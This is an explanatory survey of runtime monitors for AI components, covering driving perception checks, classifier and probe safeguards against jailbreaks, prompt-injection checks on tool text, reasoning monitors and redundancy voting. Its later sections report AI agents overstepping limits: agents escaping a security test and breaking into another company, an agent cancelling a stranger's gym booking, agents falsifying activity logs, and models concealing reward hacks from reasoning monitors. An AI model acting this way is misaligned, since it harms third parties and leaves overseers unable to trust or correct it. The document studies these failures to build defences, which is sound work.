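In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) trained a network on three types of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures, and then gave it a fourth. For most of the unknown pictures, the network put nearly all the probability on one or two of the known types, just as it did for familiar pictures. A monitor based on confidence needed a very high threshold to reject the unknown pictures. Even with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, it performed poorly when the network knew only a few of the classes in the test. Ferreira and colleagues found in their survey that confidence scores look promising for detecting unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, but seem to do worse at detecting a model's errors.

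Calibration corrects the scale of the confidence scores. A model is calibrated if 80 percent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other value. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax. For example, raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 give a largest probability of 0.98, and dividing the scores by 2 first lowers that probability to 0.82. The developer chooses the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on data kept out of training. The predicted class stays the same, so this method doesn't correct wrong answers.

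Calibration also doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers with confidence 0.99 and only 900 are right. Calibration might lower the confidence to 0.90. A designer who needs 99 percent accuracy could then see that these answers aren't good enough. But the 100 wrong answers would still have the same score as the 900 right ones, so no threshold could separate them.

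The correction also holds only for data like the data the developer calibrated on. A network calibrated in sunshine may be overconfident again in fog. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true distribution of driving situations, which can vary widely between drivers, so it is hard to guarantee any bound on the calibration error.

### Stability under small changes

Some detectors of adversarial pictures transform the input and compare the model's answers. The same check can show that the answer to an ordinary picture is fragile. For example, compressing a photograph slightly should not change the model's answer from "pedestrian" to "traffic sign". A related method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same picture, randomly switching off some of its neurons each time. The more the answers vary, the less the system should rely on them.

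Ferreira and colleagues note that the main drawback is having to run the network several times. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, processing the original and five altered copies one after another takes 60 milliseconds, but a camera recording 30 frames per second delivers a new picture every 33 milliseconds. The developer also has to choose alterations that don't change the correct answer, since a strong blur can hide a distant pedestrian. A network that has learned a wrong cue may give the same wrong answer for the original and every copy.

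### Reading the model's internal state

Between the input and the answer, a network computes thousands of intermediate values called activations. An activation monitor compares them with the values the network produced during training, because a network may reach a normal-looking answer in an abnormal way.

Henzinger and colleagues introduced a simple version called box abstraction. They run the trained network on its training data, keep the examples it classifies correctly, and record the smallest and largest activation of each neuron in a chosen layer, separately for each class. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) gives the formal rule, which flags an input x if any neuron i has an activation fᵢ(x) outside its range [mᵢ, Mᵢ].

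In one of their examples, the layer has two neurons, and four training inputs of one class produce these activations:

| Training input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Fourth | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Range the monitor stores | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |

Now the network assigns a new input with activations of 0.45 and 0.30 to this class. The first activation is within its range but the second is too low, so the monitor rejects the answer. An input with activations of 0.30 and 0.51 would pass, although no training input combined the lowest value of one neuron with the highest value of the other. Separate range checks on brightness and edges have the same weakness. Henzinger and colleagues reduce it by sorting each class's activations into clusters and then drawing a smaller box around each cluster.

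The monitor needs access to the activations of at least one layer while the model runs, and a set of labeled examples for recording the ranges. It doesn't require retraining or changing the model. A developer who buys a model and receives only its final answers can't use this method but could still use plausibility checks.

The monitor needs little memory or computation, because each box requires only two stored numbers and two comparisons per neuron. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Henzinger and colleagues needed less than three minutes to cluster the activations from 60,000 pictures and build the boxes. Checking 10,000 new pictures while monitoring four layers took about two seconds on a laptop, or 0.2 milliseconds per picture. More precise shapes took far longer to check and did worse than boxes in four layers.

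Too little training data makes the boxes too small, which causes false alarms. This happened with German traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 pictures per type. The team compensated by enlarging every box by 10 percent, but larger boxes also let more errors through.

Dario and colleagues tested a box monitor on their runway detector. They recorded activations from the last layer before the output, using only correct detections, and ran the monitor on 2,212 computer-generated test pictures. The detector made an error on 20.2 percent of them. The monitor caught about a fifth of these errors, which left 16.2 percent of pictures with an uncaught error. It also wrongly rejected another 6.6 percent of pictures, so more than half of its alarms were false. The monitor did worse on corrupted pictures. With the heaviest artificial noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6 percent of pictures, and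 the monitor flagged only about one in seventeen of these errors.

### Why missed objects are harder to catch

If a detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the monitor can examine the false detection's size, position, confidence score and activations, any of which may look wrong. If the detector misses a real pedestrian, there may be no such record to examine, and the output for that part of the road is the same as for an empty road. The radar check described above has the same limitation, because it starts from a vehicle the model has predicted.

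A confidence threshold can make this problem worse. Detectors score every candidate object and drop those below the threshold. Raising the threshold removes false objects, but it also removes real ones with low scores. When a detector drops a candidate, its output shows no object there, whereas a classifier with a reject option can signal that it has no reliable answer.

Checking for consistency over time helps if the detector saw the object earlier. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines the case of a stopped car ahead. The tracker keeps the car in its map through short gaps in detection and drops it only after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then lead to a crash, so a monitor has to raise the alarm early in a long gap. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, there are no earlier detections to check against.

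Adding a second sensor is a form of redundancy that could reveal an object the detector missed. Without one, the remaining evidence is in the picture and the network's activations. A partly hidden cyclist may leave some trace in the early layers even if the detector misses the cyclist. Several recent monitors learn to recognize such traces. Their developers run the detector on labeled pictures, mark each picture in which it missed something, and train a small network to predict those marks from the activations.

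### Experiments with monitors for missed objects

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) presents a monitor that averages the activations in each of four layers and learns how much weight to give each layer. Keser and Knoll tested it with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, on two collections of driving pictures, KITTI and BDD100K, the second of which is larger and has more varied weather and light. They counted a picture as bad if the detector missed at least one labeled vehicle or person. They compared their monitor with one that used only the detector's confidence scores. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad picture a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one.

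| Detector and dataset | AUROC, confidence only | AUROC, LFA | Bad pictures missed, confidence only | Bad pictures missed, LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.85 | 0.91 | 18% | 21% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.74 | 0.84 | 31% | 20% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.80 | 0.80 | 42% | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.70 | 0.72 | 17% | 3% |

Activations added a good deal of information on KITTI and very little on BDD100K. Because AUROC was almost equal on BDD100K, the large drop in missed pictures there probably comes mostly from a stricter threshold, which also causes more false alarms. The monitor needs little computation, with 1.8 million parameters and a running time below a millisecond.

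Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, studied only failures to detect people. Their monitor compares the activations of the detector, YOLOv8, with a description of the same picture from DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained without labels. It turns each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. In training, the monitor learns to make the angle small when the detector has found everyone and large when it has missed someone. Two random lists of this length are almost always close to a right angle apart, so an input that neither model can interpret should produce a large angle and raise an alarm by default.

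The team trained and tuned the monitor on 64,115 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and tested it on 2,693 others, with the threshold set for false alarms on 5 percent of good pictures. YOLOv8 found 64.3 percent of the people in all the test pictures, and 84.5 percent of those in the pictures the monitor accepted. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs, applied to the same activations, raised the figure to at most 65.5 percent. Most of the misses were in ordinary photographs. The comparison favours the new monitor, because it was trained on labelled misses and the others weren't. But a monitor trained on the same labels using DINO alone raised the figure to only 69.1 percent.

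In the pictures the monitor accepted, 84.5 percent of people were found, so about one in six was still missed. The system must also handle the rejected pictures safely. The benefit was smaller in unfamiliar conditions. The share of people found rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent in pictures with rain, snow or fog, and from 29.1 to 34.2 percent on average across six unfamiliar sets, which included cartoons and sketches as well as bad weather. Running DINO on every picture adds a lot of computation, so Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames in a video.

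In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) used laser scans instead of photographs and tested whether a short history of scans would help the monitor. They ran the CenterPoint detector on nuScenes, a set of 20-second driving scenes. A scan counted as bad if the detector missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car, or misplaced one by more than three metres. Their monitor summarizes each group of activations with five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and uses four scans covering 1.5 seconds.

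Adding history raised AUROC slightly, from 0.686 for a single scan to 0.704. The detector's confidence scored 0.436, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the detector misses more objects in crowded scenes, which usually also contain some object that it detects with high confidence.

This monitor raises too many false alarms to be used alone. Of the 6,019 test scans, 918 were bad. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of the bad scans, the monitor also flagged 75.9 percent of the good ones. With about 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones, a flagged scan was only slightly more likely to be bad than a scan picked at random. At a threshold that caught half, it still flagged 24 percent of the good scans. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore propose it as an additional signal that takes little compute and can be combined with other evidence.

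The choice of layer made a clear difference in these experiments, and the best layer varied. The laser monitor worked best with early and middle layers, and adding a later one made it worse. Keser and Knoll's monitor gave the most weight to the second of four layers on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K. Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on which layer to monitor, so developers have to test the layers for each model and dataset.

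## Input and output monitors around language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a monitor can check the answer while the model is still writing it. What counts as a failure also differs between chatbots and driving systems. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the developer wants a refusal, so an accurate recipe is a failure of the AI component. Many chatbot monitors look for this kind of failure and don't check facts. They mainly guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get answers the model was trained not to give.

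### One request from prompt to answer

Suppose a student asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. An input classifier, usually a smaller language model, reads the prompt and scores it from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. The score is 0.1, well below a threshold of 0.8, so the system passes the prompt to the main model. As the main model writes, an output classifier reads the answer so far and updates a second score after every token. This score rises to 0.4 when the answer mentions a toxic gas but stays below the threshold, so the student gets the whole answer. If the student had asked how to produce the gas in quantity, the input classifier would probably have blocked the prompt before the main model wrote anything.

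The system can also escalate a doubtful case to a more accurate classifier or, if a delay is acceptable, to a person.

Checking every token lets users read the answer as it appears, but the system can't take back words it has already shown. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore trained their output classifier to predict at each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as one prediction passes the threshold. During their tests, an error in the software that cuts off the text let some users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

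### Training a classifier from written rules

Few real conversations about making chemical weapons are available for training a classifier, so Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic generated examples instead. They started with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that sorts topics into harmful ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry.

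A language model without safety training then wrote prompts and answers for every topic on both lists. The team translated and paraphrased these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate new attacks. They added ordinary harmless questions, then trained a language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. The harmless list is essential for keeping refusals down, because a classifier whose only chemistry examples were harmful could learn to block the whole subject.

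The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percent more refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection at a given false alarm rate.

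Developers can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples, which is much faster than collecting real ones. But the classifier covers only threats that the rules describe. One trained to detect questions about chemical weapons won't protect a payment agent from an invoice that contains an instruction to use a different bank account.

### How well the 2025 classifiers worked

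Anthropic published results for two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, and the headline figures for attacks, refusals and compute don't all come from the same version. The earlier version was a prototype tuned to block as much as possible. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all the questions in a field. They offered rewards of up to 15,000 dollars, and about 183 people took an active part. The test used ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on attacks, but none of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot,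 which made it impractical.

Universal jailbreaks are the focus because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, the chance of getting all ten steps of a process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, so the result is only a rough guide. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model to illustrate the benefit of their classifiers.

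The team also measured how much each classifier contributed, using a sample of prompts from the bounty program. A model with safety training alone gave harmful answers to about 14 percent of them. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 percent.

The later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless topics and rules that covered only chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own summary, describes a test with 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts. The attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time against the model without classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

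Anthropic then let the public attack its classifiers for a week in February 2025, challenging participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. By the end, four of the 339 participants had, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Still, the test is a better measure of how well the classifiers resist a determined attacker than the 4.4 percent figure, because participants could change their methods as they learned what the classifiers blocked.

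### Harm that is visible only in the whole exchange

If a chatbot writes, "Yes, but use twice as much and keep it sealed overnight," an output classifier that reads only the answer can't tell whether the advice is about bread dough or a poison. The question may be just as unclear without the answer. An attacker can exploit this by arranging a conversation so that the question and the answer each look harmless on their own.

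In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in further tests of Anthropic's 2025 design. They replaced its two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt alone and then reads the prompt and answer together as the model writes.

Testers again tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The team counted an attack as high-risk if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the 2025 design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. The exchange classifier needed about 50 percent more computation because a larger model read every answer.

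Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it took GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other. Classifiers may therefore make the help an attacker gets less useful even when they fail to block it. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that harm the answers less.

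### A cheap check before an expensive one

Almost all conversations are harmless, so running a large classifier on every one wastes most of the computation. In a two-stage cascade, a cheap check reads everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more accurate classifier. The average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the accurate classifier, and e is the share of exchanges that the system escalates.

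Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The smaller one cost about a third as much as the larger, and the system escalated about 10 percent of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

C = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The cascade therefore uses 57 percent less compute than running the larger classifier on everything. The smaller classifier accounts for about 77 percent of the remaining compute, so escalating fewer cases would save little, and further savings had to come from a first check that uses less compute.

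They used a linear probe, which reads activations the main model already computes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. It learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, so it targets one particular kind of problem, whereas the box monitors described earlier learn the normal range of activations from correct answers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

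A single word can produce a high score by accident, so the team averaged scores over 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 each score −2, the average is about −1.4, which indicates harmless text. Harmful passages tend to produce high scores over many tokens in a row, so their average stays high.

The final system escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic. With a first check that costs almost nothing, the average becomes

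C = 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

or about an eighth of the cost of the earlier cascade.

A cascade runs its accurate classifier only on exchanges flagged by a first check that needs less computation, so it can miss attacks the accurate classifier would have caught. If the first check flags 98 percent of attacks and the accurate classifier catches 95 percent of those, the cascade catches about 93 percent. Designers therefore set a low threshold for the first check. The extra false alarms use some computation, but they don't lead to refusals unless the accurate classifier also flags the exchange.

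Anthropic's system keeps the probe's score after escalation and combines it with the score from the accurate classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 combine to −0.7. A system that blocks scores above 0 would let this exchange through. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the separate classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

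### Results of the 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They ran the final one on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to measure how much it would refuse.

| Design | Relative compute | High-risk attacks found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
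| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 classifiers. Part of this saving came from an updated and better optimized classifier, which cut the added compute to a third before the team created the cascade by putting a check that uses less compute in front of it.

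The evidence for a large drop in refusals is weak. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent in 2025, but that earlier figure came from a small sample of 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the 2025 design, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. Measured from that rate, the drop is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

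Testers found too few successful attacks to rank the three newer designs. If the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two language models, testers would still have found one attack or none about half the time. But the three newer designs, which read question and answer together, had a combined eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the design that read them separately. This comparison isn't exact either, because the guarded models and the rewards also changed between tests.

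Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty program for the cascade of two language models found none either, but experts working outside the program later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty program shows how hard an attack is for its participants, but other attackers may be more skilled or patient.

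### Probes for cyber misuse in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to distinguish from harmless ones because people defending a network ask many of the same questions as people attacking it. The findings informed the monitors Google deployed.

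Long prompts caused the most trouble for the probes. Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a few lines. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If 100 consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 99,900 score −1, the average is −0.99, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, here 5.

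The table compares the two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test prompts | Simple averaging probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests, wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions, wrongly flagged | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Short attack requests, missed | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts, missed | 99% | 3% | 6% |
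| Attacks developed over several turns, missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Attack requests disguised by another model, missed | 48% | 42% | 21% |

Although trained only on short prompts, the preferred probe solved most of the problem with long ones. Training a probe directly on long prompts cost 22 times as much. Using the highest score is also risky, because a longer text has more chances to produce an accidental peak. One probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens wrongly flagged 44 percent of harmless long prompts.

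Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low, treats it as an attack if the score is very high, and sends all other prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best version made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the difference in errors could be due to chance. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never blocks anything alone. Letting a probe block prompts alone saves computation, but its high-confidence mistakes go uncorrected.

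Neither probes nor language models handled disguised requests well. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt, so developers also need other protections.

### How developers combine these monitors

OpenAI has also used a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the systems OpenAI described in 2025 start with a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation concerns a topic such as biology. A slower classifier then reads the conversations that do. A topic filter is simple to build and hard to confuse with unusual phrasing, but it also escalates harmless conversations on the topic, such as students' questions about biology homework. Anthropic trained its probe to find harmful exchanges within the topic, so it can escalate fewer conversations.

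Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists several layers for a newer model, separating safeguards that act while the model is answering from monitoring after launch, which can lead to action against an account. A classifier has to assess a single exchange almost immediately, while account monitoring can consider many conversations over weeks. Anthropic gives the example of investigating users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, then updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness.

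The same report also covers trusted access, which gives some users a system with different safeguards. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first released the model to selected cybersecurity defenders. Trusted access is a practical answer to the problem that Kramár and colleagues faced. If an attacker and a defender can send the same prompt, a classifier that reads only the prompt cannot tell them apart, but a check on the user's identity might.

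### Checking the text that tools return

An agent reads much more than its user's request. When a clerk tells the payment agent to process the day's invoices, the request is harmless, but an invoice that the agent hasn't opened yet may contain dangerous text. A check on the clerk's prompt would miss that text, so the system needs another input monitor that reads each document, web page or message before the agent does.

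This gives a system around the payment agent several points at which to check text:

| Text | What the monitor looks for | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | A forbidden or unauthorized task | A clerk asks the agent to run the payroll |
| Text returned by a tool | Instructions meant for the agent | An invoice tells the agent to ignore its approved list |
| Written reasoning | A plan that departs from the task | The agent considers adding a payee to the list itself |
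| The final report | A mismatch with what happened | The agent reports a payment that the bank rejected |

A monitor has to check tool text differently from a user's prompt, because tool text, such as an invoice, isn't supposed to give the agent instructions. But invoices normally contain requests such as "please pay within 14 days", so a monitor that flagged every request would be useless. It has to distinguish these ordinary requests from text meant to control the agent.

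Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a proposed model called Scientist AI, which would predict the consequences of an agent's actions. Its training data would record who said what. A company's statement that its product is safe would count as evidence that the company said so, and the model would assess separately whether the product is safe. A monitor can treat documents the same way. An invoice with new bank details shows only that someone wrote them there, so the system should confirm the change with the supplier.

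False alarms add up over a long task. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of documents and the agent reads 50, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. Stopping the whole task at each alarm would make the agent tiresome to use. The system could instead set aside the flagged invoice and process the rest. It could also use ordinary software to extract the amount, date and account number, and give the agent only those. A field that accepts only a number would keep out hidden instructions, but it would still accept a fraudster's account number.

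An agent can do harm even when none of the text is harmful. Lu and Bengio recount a case from ABC News in which an Australian user asked an agent whether it could move them up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately asked it to undo this, but it couldn't restore the reservation. A classifier for forbidden requests would have had no reason to block the user's question. The harm came from the cancellation, so the system needed a rule on the agent's actions or a monitor that detected the plan beforehand.

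### Monitoring written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A second language model can check this text for signs of a bad plan, which gives the system a chance to intervene before the first model acts. The reasoning may also reveal the purpose of a step that looks ordinary in isolation.

Agents sometimes state such plans openly. Lu and Bengio describe an incident, reported by OpenAI in July 2026, where agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but justified it by noting that other agents were doing the same. In a separate group of incidents, an older Claude model kept attacking a target after recognizing that it was probably a real organization, while a newer model that reached the same conclusion stopped.

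These records were useful to investigators, but the monitoring came too late to prevent the damage. Anthropic found its incidents in a later review. OpenAI staff noticed unauthorized communication between agents in May but didn't recognize how serious it was. The broader investigation began only on July 19. Lu and Bengio recommend checking each consequential action before the agent carries it out. The surrounding software can then permit the action, add restrictions, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

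Written reasoning is useful only as long as it reflects what the model is doing, and training can weaken that connection. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model. The grading process could see the model's written reasoning, so training put direct pressure on what the model wrote there. Google looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. During the run, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

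Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning of training and 126 at the end. A perfect monitor of the reasoning would have found 89 at the beginning and 80 at the end, and the number it missed would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the alarms would conclude that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run.

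A system can still use an alarm to block an action during operation. The risk comes from training the model to avoid alarms, because it may learn to leave out the incriminating sentence but keep the plan. Some models may be able to do this without such training. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored very high on a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet.

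Developers therefore need to compare the agent's reasoning with records of what it did, and the agent must not be able to alter those records. In the OpenAI incident, agents developed ways to make an activity log show one command when they had run another, and about 7 percent of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. Lu and Bengio propose a separate monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. The agent can't write to this monitor and is less likely to notice it. The monitor can't intervene directly, so it must alert a person or another control system that can act in time.

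## Redundancy: several channels for the same task

An output monitor has to evaluate an answer by indirect signs, such as low confidence or unusual activations. Redundancy gives the system another answer to compare it with. A small program, usually a comparator or a voter, selects which channel's answer to use, if any.

### Comparing, voting and switching

With two channels, a comparator accepts an answer only if both channels give it. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early systems that ran a pair of different programs this way. On the Airbus A310, the pair controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a delay, and backup procedures let the aircraft fly on and land safely. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden,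 the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

A comparator with two channels detects an error but can't tell which channel made it. That is enough if the system has a safe state, such as a stopped train. Three channels can also mask an error, meaning the system carries on with the right answer. In two-out-of-three voting, the voter uses the answer that at least two channels give. Measurements rarely match exactly, so the voter can take the middle value instead. If a camera, a radar and a laser put an obstacle at 30, 31 and 75 metres, the car uses 31. The voter should still report the outlier. Once a channel has failed permanently, the remaining two can detect the next error but not mask it.

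A standby channel takes over when a monitor finds that the main channel has failed. This works well for a processor that stops responding, because that failure is easy to detect. A confident wrong answer from a learned model may never trigger the switch. Suppose the main channel is wrong in 5 percent of cases, the monitor catches 60 percent of those errors, and the standby is right 95 percent of the time. The system then gives a wrong answer in 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 × 0.05 = 2.15 percent of cases. Nearly all of these are errors the monitor missed, so a better standby would hardly help.

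### How many channels must agree

Two-out-of-three voting belongs to a larger family, k-out-of-n voting, in which the system acts when at least k of its n channels call for it. If each channel calls for action with probability q, and the channels are independent, the probability that the system acts is

P = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i channels out of n. Suppose each channel in a car misses 5 percent of obstacles and reports an obstacle in 1 percent of pictures of a clear road. The table shows the results for different braking rules.

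| The car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Obstacles missed | Braking on a clear road |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 5% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three | 0.725% | 0.03% |
| Any of three | 0.0125% | 2.97% |

Requiring both channels to agree nearly doubles the number of missed obstacles. A designer therefore has to decide which error is dangerous before choosing the rule. For the payment agent, sending money is the dangerous action, so the cautious rule is to require both channels to approve the account number.

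### Identical copies and diverse channels

Identical copies of a network protect against random hardware faults but not against an error that every copy has learned. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, gave a network the same picture 10,000 times and got the same output every time. A second copy would have given that output too, even if it was wrong.

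*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains why engineers had hoped for more from redundant software. Hardware parts wear out separately, so duplicating them can greatly improve reliability, but this doesn't necessarily hold for design faults in software. Even in hardware, all the channels can share a weakness. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

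Designers therefore make the channels different. They can use different sensors, such as a camera and a radar, so that darkness affects only one. They can also train the networks on different data or use different types of model. Each choice removes some shared causes of failure but leaves others. A camera and a radar with separate networks may still depend on the same clock, or on training labels from the same people.

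Diversity can also make each channel worse. Doran and Reif split 60,000 training pictures of handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Adding the two networks' output scores gave 99.57 percent accuracy, compared with 99.58 percent for a single network trained on all the pictures. The difference is one picture in the test set of 10,000, so using a second network did not improve accuracy.

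*Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications* (Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay, 2024) proposes having several monitors vote on whether to trust an answer, but warns against counting softmax confidence and its temperature-scaled version as separate channels. Both are calculated from the same raw scores, so a misleading score affects both.

### The error of a two-out-of-three vote

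Suppose each of three channels is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A particular pair is wrong while the remaining channel is right with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. All three are wrong with probability p³. The vote fails in either case, so its error is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.05, this is 0.0075 − 0.00025 = 0.00725, about a seventh of the error of a single channel. The formula counts every case with two wrong channels as a failure. But if the two wrong answers differ, a majority voter would find no majority and could raise an alarm, so the formula slightly overestimates the error for tasks with many possible answers.

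With the same error rates, comparing two channels lets a wrong answer through in at most 0.05² = 0.25 percent of cases, fewer than with the vote. But the comparator withholds the answer whenever exactly one channel is wrong, which happens in 9.5 percent of cases. The third channel mainly improves availability, because the vote can still produce an answer when one channel is wrong.

Now suppose that some shared cause, such as glare that blinds every sensor, defeats all three channels in 1 percent of cases. In the other 99 percent they make independent errors at a rate of 4 percent. Each channel alone is still wrong about 5 percent of the time, so tests of single channels would reveal no difference. The error of the vote becomes

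0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.04² − 2 × 0.04³) = 0.0146

which is twice as high as before. The shared cause, or common-mode failure, accounts for more than two thirds of it.

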